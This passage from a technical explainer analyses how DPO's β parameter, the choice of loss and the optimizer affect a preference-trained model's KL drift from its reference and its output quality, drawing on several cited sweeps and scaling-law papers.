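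For example, suppose the stored points lie close to 0 and 0.8, and the trained distribution has shifted by 0.8, so its peaks are now at 0, 0.8 and 1.6. The stored points still lie under peaks of about the right height, so half the squared margin between a point at 0 and a point at 0.8 is only 0.17. But 30% of the probability is now near 1.6, where the reference distribution has almost none, and the reverse KL is about 9.6 nats. A small shift in either direction from here raises the squared penalty, so gradient steps on it would not bring the distribution back.

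DPO starts from a copy of the reference model rather than at such a point, so the example has little bearing on the first steps of training. It matters more once the preference term has moved the model far from the reference, because the squared penalty may then fail to pull the model back.

### Measurements on summarization models

To see whether language models show the same pattern, Tang and colleagues trained models with 700 million parameters on a public set of summaries with human preference labels. Each run started from the reference model and kept β fixed. During training, they estimated the reverse KL and half the mean squared margin over stored pairs.

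With IPO's squared loss, the penalty and the KL divergence rose together when β was large and the penalty stayed low. When β was small, the penalty grew quickly and its relationship with the KL divergence became hard to predict. The usual reading of β therefore works best at settings where the model moves least from its reference.

Within the well-behaved region, the KL divergence ranged from about 0.3 to 32 and the squared penalty from about 0.03 to 3.2. Tang and colleagues describe the variation in KL as an order of magnitude more drastic and warn that small changes in the penalty can cause much larger changes in KL. Proportionally, though, both ranges are equally wide, each covering a factor of about 100, and KL is about ten times as high as the penalty.

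For pairs sampled from a model close to the reference, half the squared margin should average about twice the reverse KL. If the low ends of the two ranges come from the same checkpoints, half the squared margin on the stored pairs was only about a twentieth of what this rule predicts. The model may have changed more on its own summaries than on the stored ones. Shifts common to both summaries in a pair may also have contributed, because they cancel out of the margin.

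The same paper compares six losses. The logistic loss corresponds to DPO, the squared loss to IPO, and the hinge loss to SLiC, another offline method. The exponential, truncated squared and Savage losses come from the literature on classification. All six depend on the model only through the margin. Tang and colleagues relabeled the data with an 11-billion-parameter model, then trained with each loss at a range of β values for 20,000 steps. The same 11-billion-parameter model judged the results, which gave a fixed standard of quality.

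For every loss, quality rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew, peaking at about the same KL. The median KL during training was lower at higher β, which supports the usual reading of β. With DPO, β = 0.01 easily produced large divergence and poor summaries, while β = 100 kept the model too close to the reference to reach the best quality.

Yet the results for neighbouring values of β formed one continuous curve. Tang and colleagues conclude that, for a given β, one can probably reach a chosen level of KL by training for the right number of steps. Drift therefore depends on at least two settings, β and the number of training steps, and a run with a high β can end up as far from the reference as a shorter run with a somewhat lower β.

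The six losses differed in KL only when β was large. At small β, even the squared loss, which has a finite target, gave about the same KL as the others. At large β, the squared and truncated squared losses gave the lowest KL, the hinge loss came next, and the logistic, exponential and Savage losses gave the highest.

The expansion around the reference does not predict this order. To second order, the exponential and squared losses have the same minimum, so they should have behaved alike, and the hinge loss has no squared term. The order better fits how the losses behave at wide margins, where the gradient falls to zero or reverses for the squared, truncated squared and hinge losses but only shrinks for the other three. The models had evidently moved far enough from the reference for the approximation to fail.

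The best value of β also depended on the source of the training labels and on which model judged the summaries. With the 11-billion-parameter judge, most losses worked best with β around 10, and the squared losses with β around 1. When Tang and colleagues trained on the original human labels and used Google's PaLM 2 to compare the summaries, nearly all the losses worked best with β between 0.1 and 1.

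### Why stored pairs leave the model under-constrained

Rafailov and colleagues use linear algebra in their 2024 paper on scaling laws to explain why so many models can share one loss. They record the log ratio u for every possible prompt and response in one long vector. Each stored pair corresponds to the difference between two entries, so the dataset corresponds to a matrix with one row per pair and one column per entry. Any change to the vector that this matrix maps to zero leaves every margin, and hence the loss, unchanged. Many such changes exist because the matrix has far more columns than rows.

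From this they prove that the loss can have infinitely many minima that give weight to responses outside the data. Starting from one minimum, they lower the log probabilities of some stored responses while preserving every margin, then give the freed probability to a response outside the dataset. Their example has three responses and two contradictory labels, one preferring the first response to the second and one the reverse. If the reference model gives those two responses equal probability, the DPO loss is lowest whenever the trained model does too. Probabilities of (0.5, 0.5, 0) are therefore optimal, but as the probabilities approach (0, 0, 1), the loss can get arbitrarily close to the same minimum.

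The proof by Rafailov and colleagues requires that some margin-preserving change affect the stored responses. Every preference dataset meets this condition, because lowering the log probabilities of all the stored responses to a prompt by the same amount changes no margin. The argument is therefore more general than the paper claims, since it calls the condition hard to meet and suggests conflicting preferences as a way to meet it. Conflicting labels still matter, because without them the DPO loss has no finite minimum for several models to share.

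The proof shows that such models exist, but not that training finds them. To test whether it does, Rafailov and colleagues set up a small decision tree in which a response is a sequence of three choices with three options each, giving 27 possible sequences. They trained a recurrent neural network on three example sequences, then ran DPO, IPO and SLiC on a single preference between two of them, at β = 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5.

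All three methods moved substantial probability to a few sequences outside the preference pair, and the trends were similar at every β. In one DPO run, the preferred sequence kept much of its probability, but three more runs with the same settings gave noisy, differing results. The researchers acknowledge that a single preference is an extreme shortage of data, but justify using it by noting that real preference datasets are also tiny compared with the models they train.

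They also suggest that a small β could itself make matters worse. Each step of a response has a value, which depends on the values of all possible next tokens, including tokens that no stored response contains. At the optimum, this value is β times the logarithm of the average of exp(next token's value/β) under the reference model. Suppose a common next token has a value of 0 and a rare one, with a probability of 1% under the reference model, has an untested value of 1. The combined value is 0.02 at β = 1 and 0.54 at β = 0.1. With a small β, one overestimated token can therefore determine what the model writes. This is still a hypothesis, and the tree experiment gives it little support, because the trends were similar at all three settings.

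### Stored responses that the reference model rarely writes

The equivalence between DPO and RLHF also depends on where the stored responses came from. Hu, He and Wipf (2024), in *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization*, state that it is exact when the pairs are drawn from the reference model. Public datasets often contain responses from other sources, and the reference model may give these very low probability.

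Any particular long response is improbable, even under the model that wrote it. A 300-token answer from the reference model with an average loss of 1 nat per token has a probability of e⁻³⁰⁰. Rarity therefore has to be judged against the reference model's own answers of similar length, and the mismatch arises when stored responses are much less probable than those answers.

In that case, the margin is a poor measure of drift. Suppose the reference gives the chosen and rejected responses probabilities of one in a million each, and training changes these probabilities to 1.8 and 0.2 in a million. The margin is 2.20, as for model A, but the reverse KL is 0.0000007. The squared penalty discourages a change that hardly affects what the model writes, and it does not limit changes in the probabilities of the responses that make up almost all of the model's output.

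Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026) study a related problem in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-Based Preference Optimization*. The reference model can give the rejected response a higher probability than the chosen one. They measured how often this happens in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, with three versions of Llama 3 8B as the reference. Even with the strongest version, which had already undergone preference training, it happened in about 45% of pairs.

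This figure shows how often the reference model gives the higher probability to the response labeled worse. It does not measure how rare the stored responses are, since even two answers sampled from the reference itself would be ranked this way about half the time if probability were unrelated to quality.

Yuan and colleagues regard that pull as a defect. In their example, β = 1 and the chosen response's log probability is 3 nats below the rejected response's under the reference model, and 1 nat below it under the trained model. The margin is 2, so the weight on the update drops from 0.50 to 0.12, although the trained model still prefers the rejected response. They propose setting the reference model's gap to zero on such pairs, which raises the weight in the example to 0.73.

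On the instruction-following benchmarks AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, they report an average relative improvement of 41.2% over DPO. Those scores measure answer quality rather than drift. The change removes the reference model from the loss on a large share of the pairs, so it weakens the squared penalty where the reference and the labels disagree.

Another remedy is a penalty that does not depend on the stored pairs. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (Hu, Kong and colleagues, 2025) combines a preference loss that omits the reference model with a forward KL term estimated on responses sampled from the reference model. The trained model never has to generate text during training, and the sampled responses can answer prompts that nobody has labelled. Among the three models in the table above, this term would separate A from B and rule out C.

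A penalty on stored pairs can miss new behaviour. Suppose a model moves 10% of its probability to a response that has a one-in-a-million chance under the reference, and reduces the probability of every other response by a tenth. The forward KL is 0.11 and the reverse KL is 1.06. If the response were even rarer under the reference, the forward KL would barely change, but the reverse KL would rise. If the stored pairs don't include this response, the margin on each of them is zero and the DPO loss is the same as at the start of training.

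### When the two penalties agree

There is one region where the penalty on stored pairs and the KL penalty coincide. Suppose that both members of each pair are independent samples from the reference model and that the trained model has moved only a little. The average of Δ²/4 over the pairs is then half the variance of the log ratio u, and the reverse KL is also approximately half that variance. If the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model and the reward gaps are small, the average margin equals the gain in reward over the reference. The whole DPO loss becomes

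log 2 − (β/2) · (gain in reward − β · KL)

Minimizing the DPO loss is the same as maximizing the RLHF objective with the same β only if the pairs come from the reference model, there are enough of them to represent its outputs, and training stays close to its starting point. The last condition is hard to meet because the wide optimal margins at common settings such as β = 0.1 lie far outside the region where the two penalties are interchangeable.

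Further from the reference model, DPO and RLHF can still share an optimum if the data cover every response. Hu, He and Wipf tested this on a toy problem with three responses, comparisons between all of them and known preference probabilities. Without restrictions on training, DPO and RLHF with the ideal reward produced practically the same model. They then added an identical weight-decay penalty to both methods to represent the limits present in all real training, and the two models grew steadily further apart as the penalty increased.

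Early stopping is another such limit, and they argue that it explains why DPO models still resemble the reference model when each pair has only one label. But a DPO model stopped early may differ from the one RLHF would produce with the same β.

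## A beta sweep on Reddit summaries

Training the same model at several values of β shows how much drift each value allows in practice. Rafailov and colleagues did this in their 2024 paper on over-optimization, the fall in true quality as training moves a model further from its reference. Drift depended clearly on β, but at any given β it also varied with model size, loss function and amount of training.

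### The runs

The models learned to summarize Reddit posts using TL;DR, a dataset of 92,000 pairs of summaries with preference labels. The researchers fine-tuned three Pythia models, with 1 billion, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters, on TL;DR to produce a reference model of each size. They then trained each reference model separately with DPO, IPO and SLiC at seven values of β, for 63 combinations in all.

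Each run made one pass through the pairs, with 128 pairs per step. At the end of the pass and at four evenly spaced points before it, each model summarized 256 held-out posts. The researchers used these summaries to estimate the KL divergence from the reference model and the win rate, which is how often GPT-4 Turbo preferred the model's summary to the one in the dataset.

With 256 posts, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 3 percentage points. The researchers also ran each combination with one random seed, because of the cost. A win-rate gap of a few points between neighbouring values of β could therefore be noise, and trends that recur across losses and model sizes are more reliable. The paper shows its KL values only in plots and describes the differences in words.

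### Drift at the end of the epoch

Under all three losses, weakening the β constraint clearly led to a higher final KL divergence. For DPO, this differs from the optimum under unanimous labels, where Azar and colleagues proved that β has no effect. The runs stopped long before any such optimum, and β affects the path towards it.

The DPO gradient weights each pair by σ(−βΔ), where Δ is the pair's margin, which explains how β affects drift. At a margin of 10 nats, the weight is 0.475 at β = 0.01, 0.269 at β = 0.1 and 0.007 at β = 0.5. A pair at that margin therefore contributes almost nothing to training when β is large, but still contributes at nearly full strength when β is small. β also multiplies the whole gradient, which on its own would slow runs with a small β. But RMSProp, the optimizer in these runs, divides each update by the recent size of the gradients, so a constant factor largely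 cancels.

At the same β, the 1B model drifted to much higher KL values than the larger models, won fewer comparisons and over-optimized almost immediately. The 6.9B model was less prone to over-optimization. A β chosen on a small model to save computing time would therefore allow a different amount of drift on a large one.

Rafailov and colleagues suggest that weaker models rely more on simple features of the preferred answers, such as length. For each model, they regressed log(π/π_ref) for sampled summaries on summary length. Length explained far more of the variation in the 1B model than in the two larger models, and more at tighter settings of β.

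Some of this correlation would appear even without a preference for length, because longer summaries will have larger log ratios if a model has drifted by a similar amount on each token.

DPO and SLiC showed the same trade-off between KL and win rate when applied to Gemma 2 2B with Anthropic's data on helpful and harmless answers, so the trends are not specific to Pythia or to summarization.

### Drift within the epoch

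At a fixed β, KL rose almost continuously during training. β therefore behaves more like a setting for the speed of drift than a limit on it, although the paper calls its β values "KL budgets". How far a run drifts depends on when it stops. Tang and colleagues reached a similar view on their own summarization models.

Win rates in loosely constrained runs peaked after about 25% of the data, then declined as KL kept growing. One appendix caption links the decline to a "low KL budget", but this probably means a low β, since the main text and the other results link the decline to wide budgets.

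The 25% mark came about 180 steps into an epoch of about 720. Because the learning rate rose gradually over the first 150 steps, the first quarter accounts for only about a sixth of the epoch's total learning rate, summed over steps. Even a single pass over the data was several times too much training for these runs.

Stopping early would help, but a developer cannot tell when to stop from the metrics logged during DPO training. For DPO and SLiC, the researchers found little or no relation between a checkpoint's win rate and the share of pairs that its implicit reward ranked correctly. IPO showed a weak positive relation, but only because larger models were better at both. The preference loss did not predict win rate any better. To find the best checkpoint, a developer has to generate answers and judge them.

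### IPO at the same β

IPO reached lower KL than DPO and SLiC at the same β and was less prone to over-optimization. The difference was clearest with the 6.9B model, where IPO controlled KL much better and showed little or no over-optimization. DPO and SLiC performed similarly.

The paper's IPO loss is (βΔ − 1)², which equals β² · (Δ − 1/β)². Its target margin is therefore 1/β, twice the 1/(2β) that Azar and colleagues proposed. At β = 0.1, the target is 10 nats instead of 5. So IPO drifted less even though this target is looser than the original one.

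As with the original IPO, the same β does not have the same strength under each loss. The table gives the value of β · Δ that minimizes each loss when a given share of judges prefers the winner.

| Share preferring the winner | DPO | SLiC | IPO, as in this sweep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 1 | 0.20 |
| 80% | 1.39 | 1 | 0.60 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 1 | 0.98 |
| 100% | unbounded | any value from 1 up | 1 |

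IPO has the lowest target at every level of disagreement, so its lower KL at equal β could partly reflect scale. For nearly even votes, DPO at twice the β would have the same target. The lack of a decline at 6.9B is better evidence for IPO, although we can't tell from runs that stay close to the reference how quality changes farther from it.

SLiC's results suggest that a finite target is not enough to limit drift. Its loss, max(0, 1 − βΔ), stops widening a pair's margin Δ at 1/β, yet SLiC over-optimized much as DPO did. This is probably because SLiC, unlike IPO, does not narrow a margin that has passed the target. All pairs share the model's weights, so updates from other pairs can keep widening that margin.

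### Quality as a function of drift

For each loss, the win rate first rose and then fell as KL increased. To describe this curve, Rafailov and colleagues borrowed a formula from research on RLHF:

R(d) = d · (α − γ log d), where d = √KL(π ‖ π_ref)

R is the gain in quality, and α and γ are constants fitted to the data. The paper writes γ as β, but DPO's β does not appear in the formula.

The formula comes from Gao, Schulman and Hilton's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Human labels are expensive, so they used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained smaller proxy reward models on its labels, optimized language models against the proxies and tracked the gold score. In the DPO version, the GPT-4 win rate replaces the gold score. The reference model already wins some comparisons, so R is best read as the gain over the reference model's win rate.

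The gain peaks where its derivative is zero, at d = exp(α/γ − 1). If s is the ratio of d to its value at the peak, the gain as a share of the maximum is s · (1 − log s), whatever the constants. A model at a quarter of the peak's KL has 85% of the maximum gain. At twice the peak's KL it has 92%, at four times 61%, and at about 7.4 times the gain is zero. If the formula holds, a moderate error in KL loses little of the gain, and stopping too early is much safer than stopping too late.

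The fit had half the error of a quadratic curve in KL, but a quadratic curve in d did about as well. The runs therefore suggest that quality rises and then falls as the square root of KL grows, but they don't show whether the logarithm belongs in the formula. The same rise and fall appeared when the researchers used forward KL, approximated from the drop in the chosen summaries' probability.

On the 2.8B model, a version of DPO that corrects for length changed the relationship between KL and win rate, and at low KL it did worse than standard DPO. Win rate still declined, so length is only one of the features that training can exploit.

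### How much drift the comparisons can support

Gao and colleagues varied the amount of preference data but found no simple law for its effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. They derive it from a simplified model in which each response has a true reward drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. For each prompt, a random fraction p of the responses is relevant, and the dataset contains M comparisons. A policy chooses a response based on the comparisons, and its KL divergence from the reference policy may not exceed K.

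Two limits apply to the policy's expected gain. A policy within K nats of the reference can gain at most σ√(2K), however good its information. The data impose the other limit. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to a given prompt, and a policy knows nothing about the rewards of the rest. The best of n normally distributed rewards exceeds the average by at most about σ√(2 log n). Together these give

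gain ≲ σ · √(2 · min(K, log(pM)))

The proof covers both noiseless labels and labels that follow the Bradley-Terry model. For a suitable choice of comparisons, Aouad and colleagues also construct a policy that comes within a factor of about √2 of the limit. They conclude that the KL budget should grow like log(pM), since a smaller budget wastes some of the data and a larger one risks over-optimization.

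The useful amount of drift therefore grows very slowly with data. Raising pM from 1,000 to 1,000,000 doubles the supportable KL, from 6.9 to 13.8 nats, but raises the maximum gain by only 41%.

To test the law, they used a 70-billion-parameter reward model to label up to 300,000 comparisons, then trained proxy reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on those labels. They optimized against the proxies by best-of-N sampling, which keeps the highest-scoring of N responses, and by reweighting the reference policy. Both methods let the experimenter control KL directly, which DPO does not. The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the gain.

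Applying the law to the 92,000 TL;DR comparisons requires a value for p, which represents how well preference data generalizes from one prompt to another. The data can support a KL of about 11.4 nats if every comparison is relevant to every post, and about 4.5 nats if only one in a thousand is.

In the same simplified model, a fixed β does not correspond to a fixed KL divergence, even at the ideal optimum, because the KL also depends on how widely rewards vary. When rewards under the reference model are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, multiplying its probabilities by exp(r/β) raises the average reward by σ²/β and produces a KL of σ²/(2β²). With σ = 1, a response one standard deviation above average beats an average one 73% of the time, and the optimum has a KL of 2 nats at β = 0.5 and 50 nats at β = 0.1. With σ = 2, both KLs are four times as large. At the common setting of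 β = 0.1, the ideal optimum can therefore be much farther from the reference model than the comparisons support, which fits the early peaks in the TL;DR runs.

### Smaller values on Mistral and Tulu

Liu and colleagues swept β down to 0.005 on Mistral and a Tulu model built on Llama 2, because they suspected that the usual 0.1 held models too close to the reference. Each run lasted up to three epochs, and they kept the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss.

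The table gives each model's AlpacaEval 2 score and ranking accuracy. For the AlpacaEval 2 score, GPT-4 compares the model's answers to 804 prompts with its own, and the result is adjusted for length. Ranking accuracy is the share of validation pairs in which the model assigns the chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one.

| β | Mistral, score | Mistral, ranking | Tulu, score | Tulu, ranking |
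|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 7.57 | 43.5% | 8.50 | 43.9% |
| 0.1 | 14.03 | 49.5% | 9.38 | 46.2% |
| 0.05 | 13.29 | 51.3% | 9.96 | 48.3% |
| 0.02 | 16.06 | 54.4% | 10.46 | 53.6% |
| 0.01 | 16.25 | 60.5% | 7.86 | 60.5% |
| 0.005 | 12.36 | 70.4% | degenerate | 68.0% |

Weaker constraints helped up to a point, as in the TL;DR sweep. With 804 prompts, a score near 16 has a standard error of up to about 1.3 points, so the dip at β = 0.05 and the order of the two best Mistral settings may be noise, but the fall at β = 0.005 is much larger.

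Ranking accuracy rose steadily as β fell, which reflects growing margins. The implicit reward ranks a pair correctly whenever the margin is positive, and it did so for 72% to 78% of pairs at every β. Smaller β values therefore did little to increase the number of pairs the models had learned, but moved the models further on those pairs. Ranking accuracy was highest at β = 0.005, where the answers were worst.

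Liu and colleagues examined individual tokens instead of measuring KL, which they consider hard to estimate reliably over so many possible responses. The marker that ends a response lost more probability than any other common token, and it lost more at smaller β, so answers generally grew longer. The average log probability of some tokens fell by 10 nats. Liu and colleagues conclude that a constraint on whole responses does not prevent extreme changes to particular tokens.

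Still, the reference model limited these changes. Without it in the loss, the best setting was β = 100, and answers were 3.6 times as long as the starting model's, compared with 1.75 times for the best DPO run. That version scored 12.84, while DPO scored 16.25. Without the reference, β sets the weight on an entropy bonus, which rewards varied output, instead of on a KL penalty.

The best β also depended on the reference model. When Liu and colleagues trained the same Mistral model against a stronger reference, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, the best β rose from 0.01 to 1, with a score of 20.25. In that setup, a larger β favours staying close to a reference that differs from the starting model, so it may even increase the distance from the starting point.

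At β = 0.01, with the same pairs and the same parameter count, the Mistral model had its best score and the Tulu model fell below its reference. In both sweeps, lowering β increased drift for a given model and loss, though other sweeps have found the opposite. Neither sweep can be used to choose a β that gives a particular KL on a new model, so a developer who needs to stay within a KL limit has to measure the divergence on fresh samples during training.

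## A beta sweep in which smaller values reduced drift

In the sweep on Reddit summaries, drift rose as β fell. Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, ran a sweep that went down to much smaller values and used a simpler optimizer. Drift rose as β fell to about 0.0025, then shrank as β fell further. At β = 0.0005, the model hardly left its reference.

### The runs

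Kruzhilov trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a 4-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, on HelpSteer3, a set of human preference labels from Nvidia. Each run made six passes through 36,299 pairs in batches of 24. Training used LoRA, a memory-saving technique that changes only a small set of added weights. The optimizer was plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which subtracts the gradient times a learning rate from the weights. The learning rate peaked at 0.0002 in every run.

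To measure drift, Kruzhilov sampled eight responses from the trained model for each of 256 validation prompts and compared their probabilities under the trained and reference models. The result is the reverse KL, though the paper calls it forward KL.

Averaged over five seeds, the final KL was 0.04 per token at β = 0.0005, 0.35 at 0.001, 0.83 at 0.002 and 0.54 at 0.01. In a denser sweep, with one to five seeds per value, the KL peaked at about 1.00 between β = 0.0025 and 0.003. By β = 0.3, it had fallen to 0.01.

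Most of these models had moved very far from the reference model. At a KL of 0.83 nats per token, a 300-token response accumulates about 250 nats. Under the law that Aouad and colleagues proposed, 36,299 comparisons would support at most about 10.5 nats per response.

Kruzhilov emphasizes that the product of β and KL grew more than a hundredfold over the sweep, so one cannot infer KL from β. Nearly all of that growth came at β values below the drift peak. From β = 0.0075 to 0.075, the product stayed between 0.0049 and 0.0058, so drift was roughly proportional to 1/β over that tenfold range.

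### Beta as a step-size multiplier

The derivative of the DPO loss with respect to the margin Δ is −β · σ(−βΔ). When β is small, the sigmoid lets updates continue to wider margins, as in the Reddit sweep. But the β in front of the sigmoid also makes every step smaller, and plain SGD does not cancel that factor as RMSProp did.

At the start of training the margin is zero and the derivative is −β/2. Under SGD, halving β therefore has the same effect on the first step as halving the learning rate. This matches the logs, where the size of the first recorded gradient, divided by β, stayed constant to within about 2% between β = 0.0005 and 0.01.

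A larger β gives a larger gradient at first, but that gradient fades faster as the margin grows. On a single pair at a margin of zero, the gradient at β = 0.01 is five times as large as at β = 0.002. The two become equal at a margin of about 250 nats, and beyond that the smaller β gives the larger gradient. A small β can therefore take a model further from the reference, but only if the run is long enough, or its learning rate high enough, to reach wide margins.

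### Where training stops

Kruzhilov turns this into a formula by assuming that training on a pair in effect stops once the gradient falls below a fixed size, τ. This threshold stands for several things at once: the noise from random batches, the decay of the learning rate and the limited number of steps. Setting β · σ(−βΔ) equal to τ and solving for the margin gives

Δ = log(β/τ − 1) / β

The formula gives a positive margin only when β is greater than 2τ. Below that, in the range Kruzhilov calls the dead zone, the gradient is already smaller than τ at the first step. Above 2τ, the margin rises steeply to a maximum of about 0.28/τ at β ≈ 4.6τ, then declines.

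For τ = 0.0006, the formula predicts that the dead zone ends at β = 0.0012 and that the margin peaks at 464 nats when β is about 0.0028. The predicted margin is 424 nats at β = 0.002, 275 at 0.01 and 51 at 0.1. The table compares the formula with the measured values.

| β | Reverse KL per token | Average margin on validation pairs | Margin from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 0.04 | 16 | 0 |
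| 0.001 | 0.35 | 28 | 0 |
| 0.002 | 0.83 | 122 | 424 |
| 0.0025 | 1.00 | 152 | 461 |
| 0.005 | 0.84 | 120 | 398 |
| 0.01 | 0.54 | 75 | 275 |
| 0.04 | 0.13 | 29 | 105 |
| 0.075 | 0.07 | 22 | 64 |
| 0.3 | 0.01 | 12 | 21 |

From the peak to β = 0.075, the measured margins follow the shape of the formula's curve but are about a third as large. Kruzhilov expected a gap, because the formula describes one pair and the margins of the 1,920 validation pairs vary widely. The sweep itself gives two estimates of τ, 0.00060 from the position of the peak and 0.00064 from a fit to the whole curve. Their agreement checks only internal consistency, as Kruzhilov acknowledges, and does not predict what another model would do.

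The margin also doesn't reliably predict KL. The runs at β = 0.001 and β = 0.04 ended with almost the same average margin, but the first had nearly three times the KL.

The model moved in the dead zone, where the formula predicts no movement. Slow training explains those runs better than the formula does. While βΔ is small, the sigmoid stays near one half, and each step widens the average margin by about β/2 times the learning rate times g², where g measures how strongly the margins respond to changes in the weights. Kruzhilov measured g at about 250 early in training, and the learning rates sum to 0.91 over all steps. The expected margin is then about 28,400 · β, or 14 nats at β = 0.0005 and 28 nats at β = 0.001. The measured values were 16 and 28 nats.

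By this calculation, both runs would have drifted further with more steps. At β = 0.002 the same estimate gives 57 nats, less than half the measured 122, so the margins must have become more responsive during training. This is consistent with the logs of a run at β = 0.0025, where g rose to about 360 by the end of the first pass.

The peak therefore has no fixed place on the β scale. In Kruzhilov's model, τ is inversely proportional to the learning rate, so a learning rate ten times higher would move the peak to a β ten times smaller. In another experiment, which used Anthropic's dialogue data, a different Qwen model and a learning rate five times as high, the run at β = 0.001 fitted the preferences better than the run at β = 0.01, the reverse of the order on HelpSteer3. This is consistent with the predicted shift but only suggestive, because the language model and the data changed along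 with the learning rate.

### Matching losses, different drift

The DPO loss depends on β and the margin only through their product. A margin of 100 nats at β = 0.01 and a margin of 50 nats at β = 0.02 both give a loss of 0.313. Two runs can therefore have the same loss curve even if one has drifted much further from the reference model.

Kruzhilov compared pairs of runs in which β times the learning rate was the same. In the first test, on the UltraFeedback dataset, one run used β = 0.01 with a learning rate of 0.001 and the other used β = 0.02 with 0.0005. The margins Δ start widening at the same speed in both runs. The product βΔ grows twice as fast in the run with β = 0.02, so its updates shrink sooner, while the margins in the other run keep widening. Once the updates in both runs have shrunk to the same degree, the runs have the same βΔ and the same loss, but the run with the smaller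 β has margins about twice as wide.

| Model and data | β values | Final validation losses | Ratio of KLs during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, UltraFeedback | 0.01 and 0.02 | 0.521 and 0.522 | 2.9 to 4.1 |
| Qwen3 4B, HelpSteer3 | 0.05 and 0.1 | 0.583 and 0.585 | about 10 |
| Ministral 3B, UltraFeedback | 0.01 and 0.03 | 0.662 and 0.659 | 6.2 to 8.0 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, Anthropic dialogues | 0.005 and 0.015 | 0.661 and 0.659 | 1.8 to 3.1 |

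In every row, the run with the smaller β drifted further. Close to the reference model, KL grows with the square of the margin, so doubling the margin would quadruple the KL, and tripling it would multiply the KL by nine. The first and third rows come near those figures. The HelpSteer3 ratio is imprecise because the run at β = 0.1 had a KL of only 0.008, close to the noise of the estimate. On the Anthropic data, the losses differed by up to 0.03 before converging, so matching the product does not guarantee matching loss curves. The first row averages four seeds, and the others each use one.

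The difference in drift also affected quality. On AlpacaEval 2, with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model as judge, the UltraFeedback run at β = 0.02 had a length-adjusted win rate of 62.4%. The run at β = 0.01 had almost the same loss and about three times the KL, and its win rate was 48.6%.

Choosing β by the lowest validation loss is therefore a mistake. In the HelpSteer3 sweep, a pair at its run's average margin has a loss of 0.52 for β = 0.0025 and 0.18 for β = 0.075, and the β = 0.0025 model had drifted 15 times as far. Kruzhilov avoids the problem by comparing runs on a validation loss that uses the trained model's own log-probability gap, with β fixed at 1 for every run.

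### A loss without the extra factor

Kruzhilov's remedy is to subtract log 2 from the DPO loss and divide the result by β:

(1/β) · log((1 + exp(−βΔ)) / 2)

Neither operation moves the minimum, so for any positive β the rescaled loss has the same optimum as DPO. Its derivative with respect to the margin Δ is −σ(−βΔ), which starts at −1/2 for every β, so β affects how soon the updates fade but not their initial size. If training effectively stops when the derivative's magnitude falls to 0.1, the margin reached is 2.2/β, which is 220 nats at β = 0.01 and 22 nats at β = 0.1. Under this assumption, a smaller β always gives a wider margin, with no peak or dead zone.

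As β approaches zero, the rescaled loss approaches −Δ/2. Its derivative becomes −1/2 at every margin, so a pair that the model already separates by hundreds of nats gets the same weight as a new one. The reference model drops out of the gradient, and the loss has no lower limit. Only the learning rate and the run length limit how far the model drifts. Kruzhilov presents β = 0 as a limiting case and does not recommend it as a default. In the trials it was less stable than any run with a positive β.

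Under SGD, rescaling the loss is equivalent to dividing the learning rate by β, so it offers no gain over ordinary DPO with a well-chosen learning rate. To test this, Kruzhilov trained both versions on HelpSteer3 at β = 0.01 with matched learning rates and eight seeds each. Their length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2 scores were 54.7% for DPO and 55.5% for the rescaled loss, a difference well within the variation between seeds. Rescaling does let β and the learning rate be tuned separately, and it makes the loss curves informative. In a single-seed version of the first UltraFeedback comparison, the final training losses were −17.5 and −9.0 instead of nearly equal.

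The paper also explains β's remaining role statistically. The usual derivation assumes that judges' choices have a noise scale of 1. If the scale is s, so that a judge prefers the first response with probability σ((r₁ − r₂)/s), then the coefficient in the DPO loss is the KL coefficient of the RLHF objective divided by s. The labels determine only this ratio. A β of 0.1 could mean a weak KL penalty with consistent judges or a strong one with erratic judges, and a sweep over β cannot distinguish these cases.

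### How much of this applies in practice

Kruzhilov's paper is a single-author preprint, and all its experiments used LoRA to fine-tune models of about 3 to 4 billion parameters. Drift peaked at β = 0.0025, a fortieth of the usual 0.1. From there up to 0.3, a smaller β brought more drift, as is usually expected.

Most developers also use Adam or its variant AdamW instead of SGD. Like RMSProp, Adam largely cancels a factor of β common to all the gradients, unless the gradients are so small that a tiny constant in the divisor, 10⁻⁸ by default, dominates them. Kruzhilov estimated from training logs that this constant halves the first updates at a β of about 0.00001 for one model and 0.0000007 for another. This threshold fell further as the gradients grew.

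Runs with AdamW on UltraFeedback are consistent with these estimates. Models trained at β = 0.000001 and below stayed close to the reference, and a model trained at 0.001 clearly learned. So under AdamW, drift starts to shrink only when β is thousands of times smaller than the values people use.

The β multiplier on the gradient matters more in short runs. It also matters more when pairs in the same batch have different values of β, because Adam rescales the gradient of the whole batch and doesn't change the pairs' relative weights.

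### Methods that adjust beta during training

The two roles of β help explain why researchers who vary it disagree about the direction of its effect. *SP^2DPO* (2026) proposes a separate β for each preference pair, set in advance by analyzing the pair's content. It says that larger values enforce stronger updates and smaller ones anchor the model more tightly to the reference, which is the opposite of the usual reading. Under SGD, Kruzhilov's sweep fits this description below its peak but not above it.

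Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *β-DPO*, follow the usual reading and adjust β once per batch. They start from the gap in implicit reward between the chosen and rejected responses, which is the margin times a base value β₀, typically 0.1. If M is the average gap in the current batch and M₀ a running average over earlier batches, the batch gets

β = β₀ · (1 + α · (M − M₀))

where α is a number between 0 and 1. With α = 0.5, a batch whose average margin is 10 nats wider than usual gets β = 0.15 instead of 0.1. The method also filters out pairs whose gap is far from the average, on the grounds that they may be mislabeled or have little left to teach.

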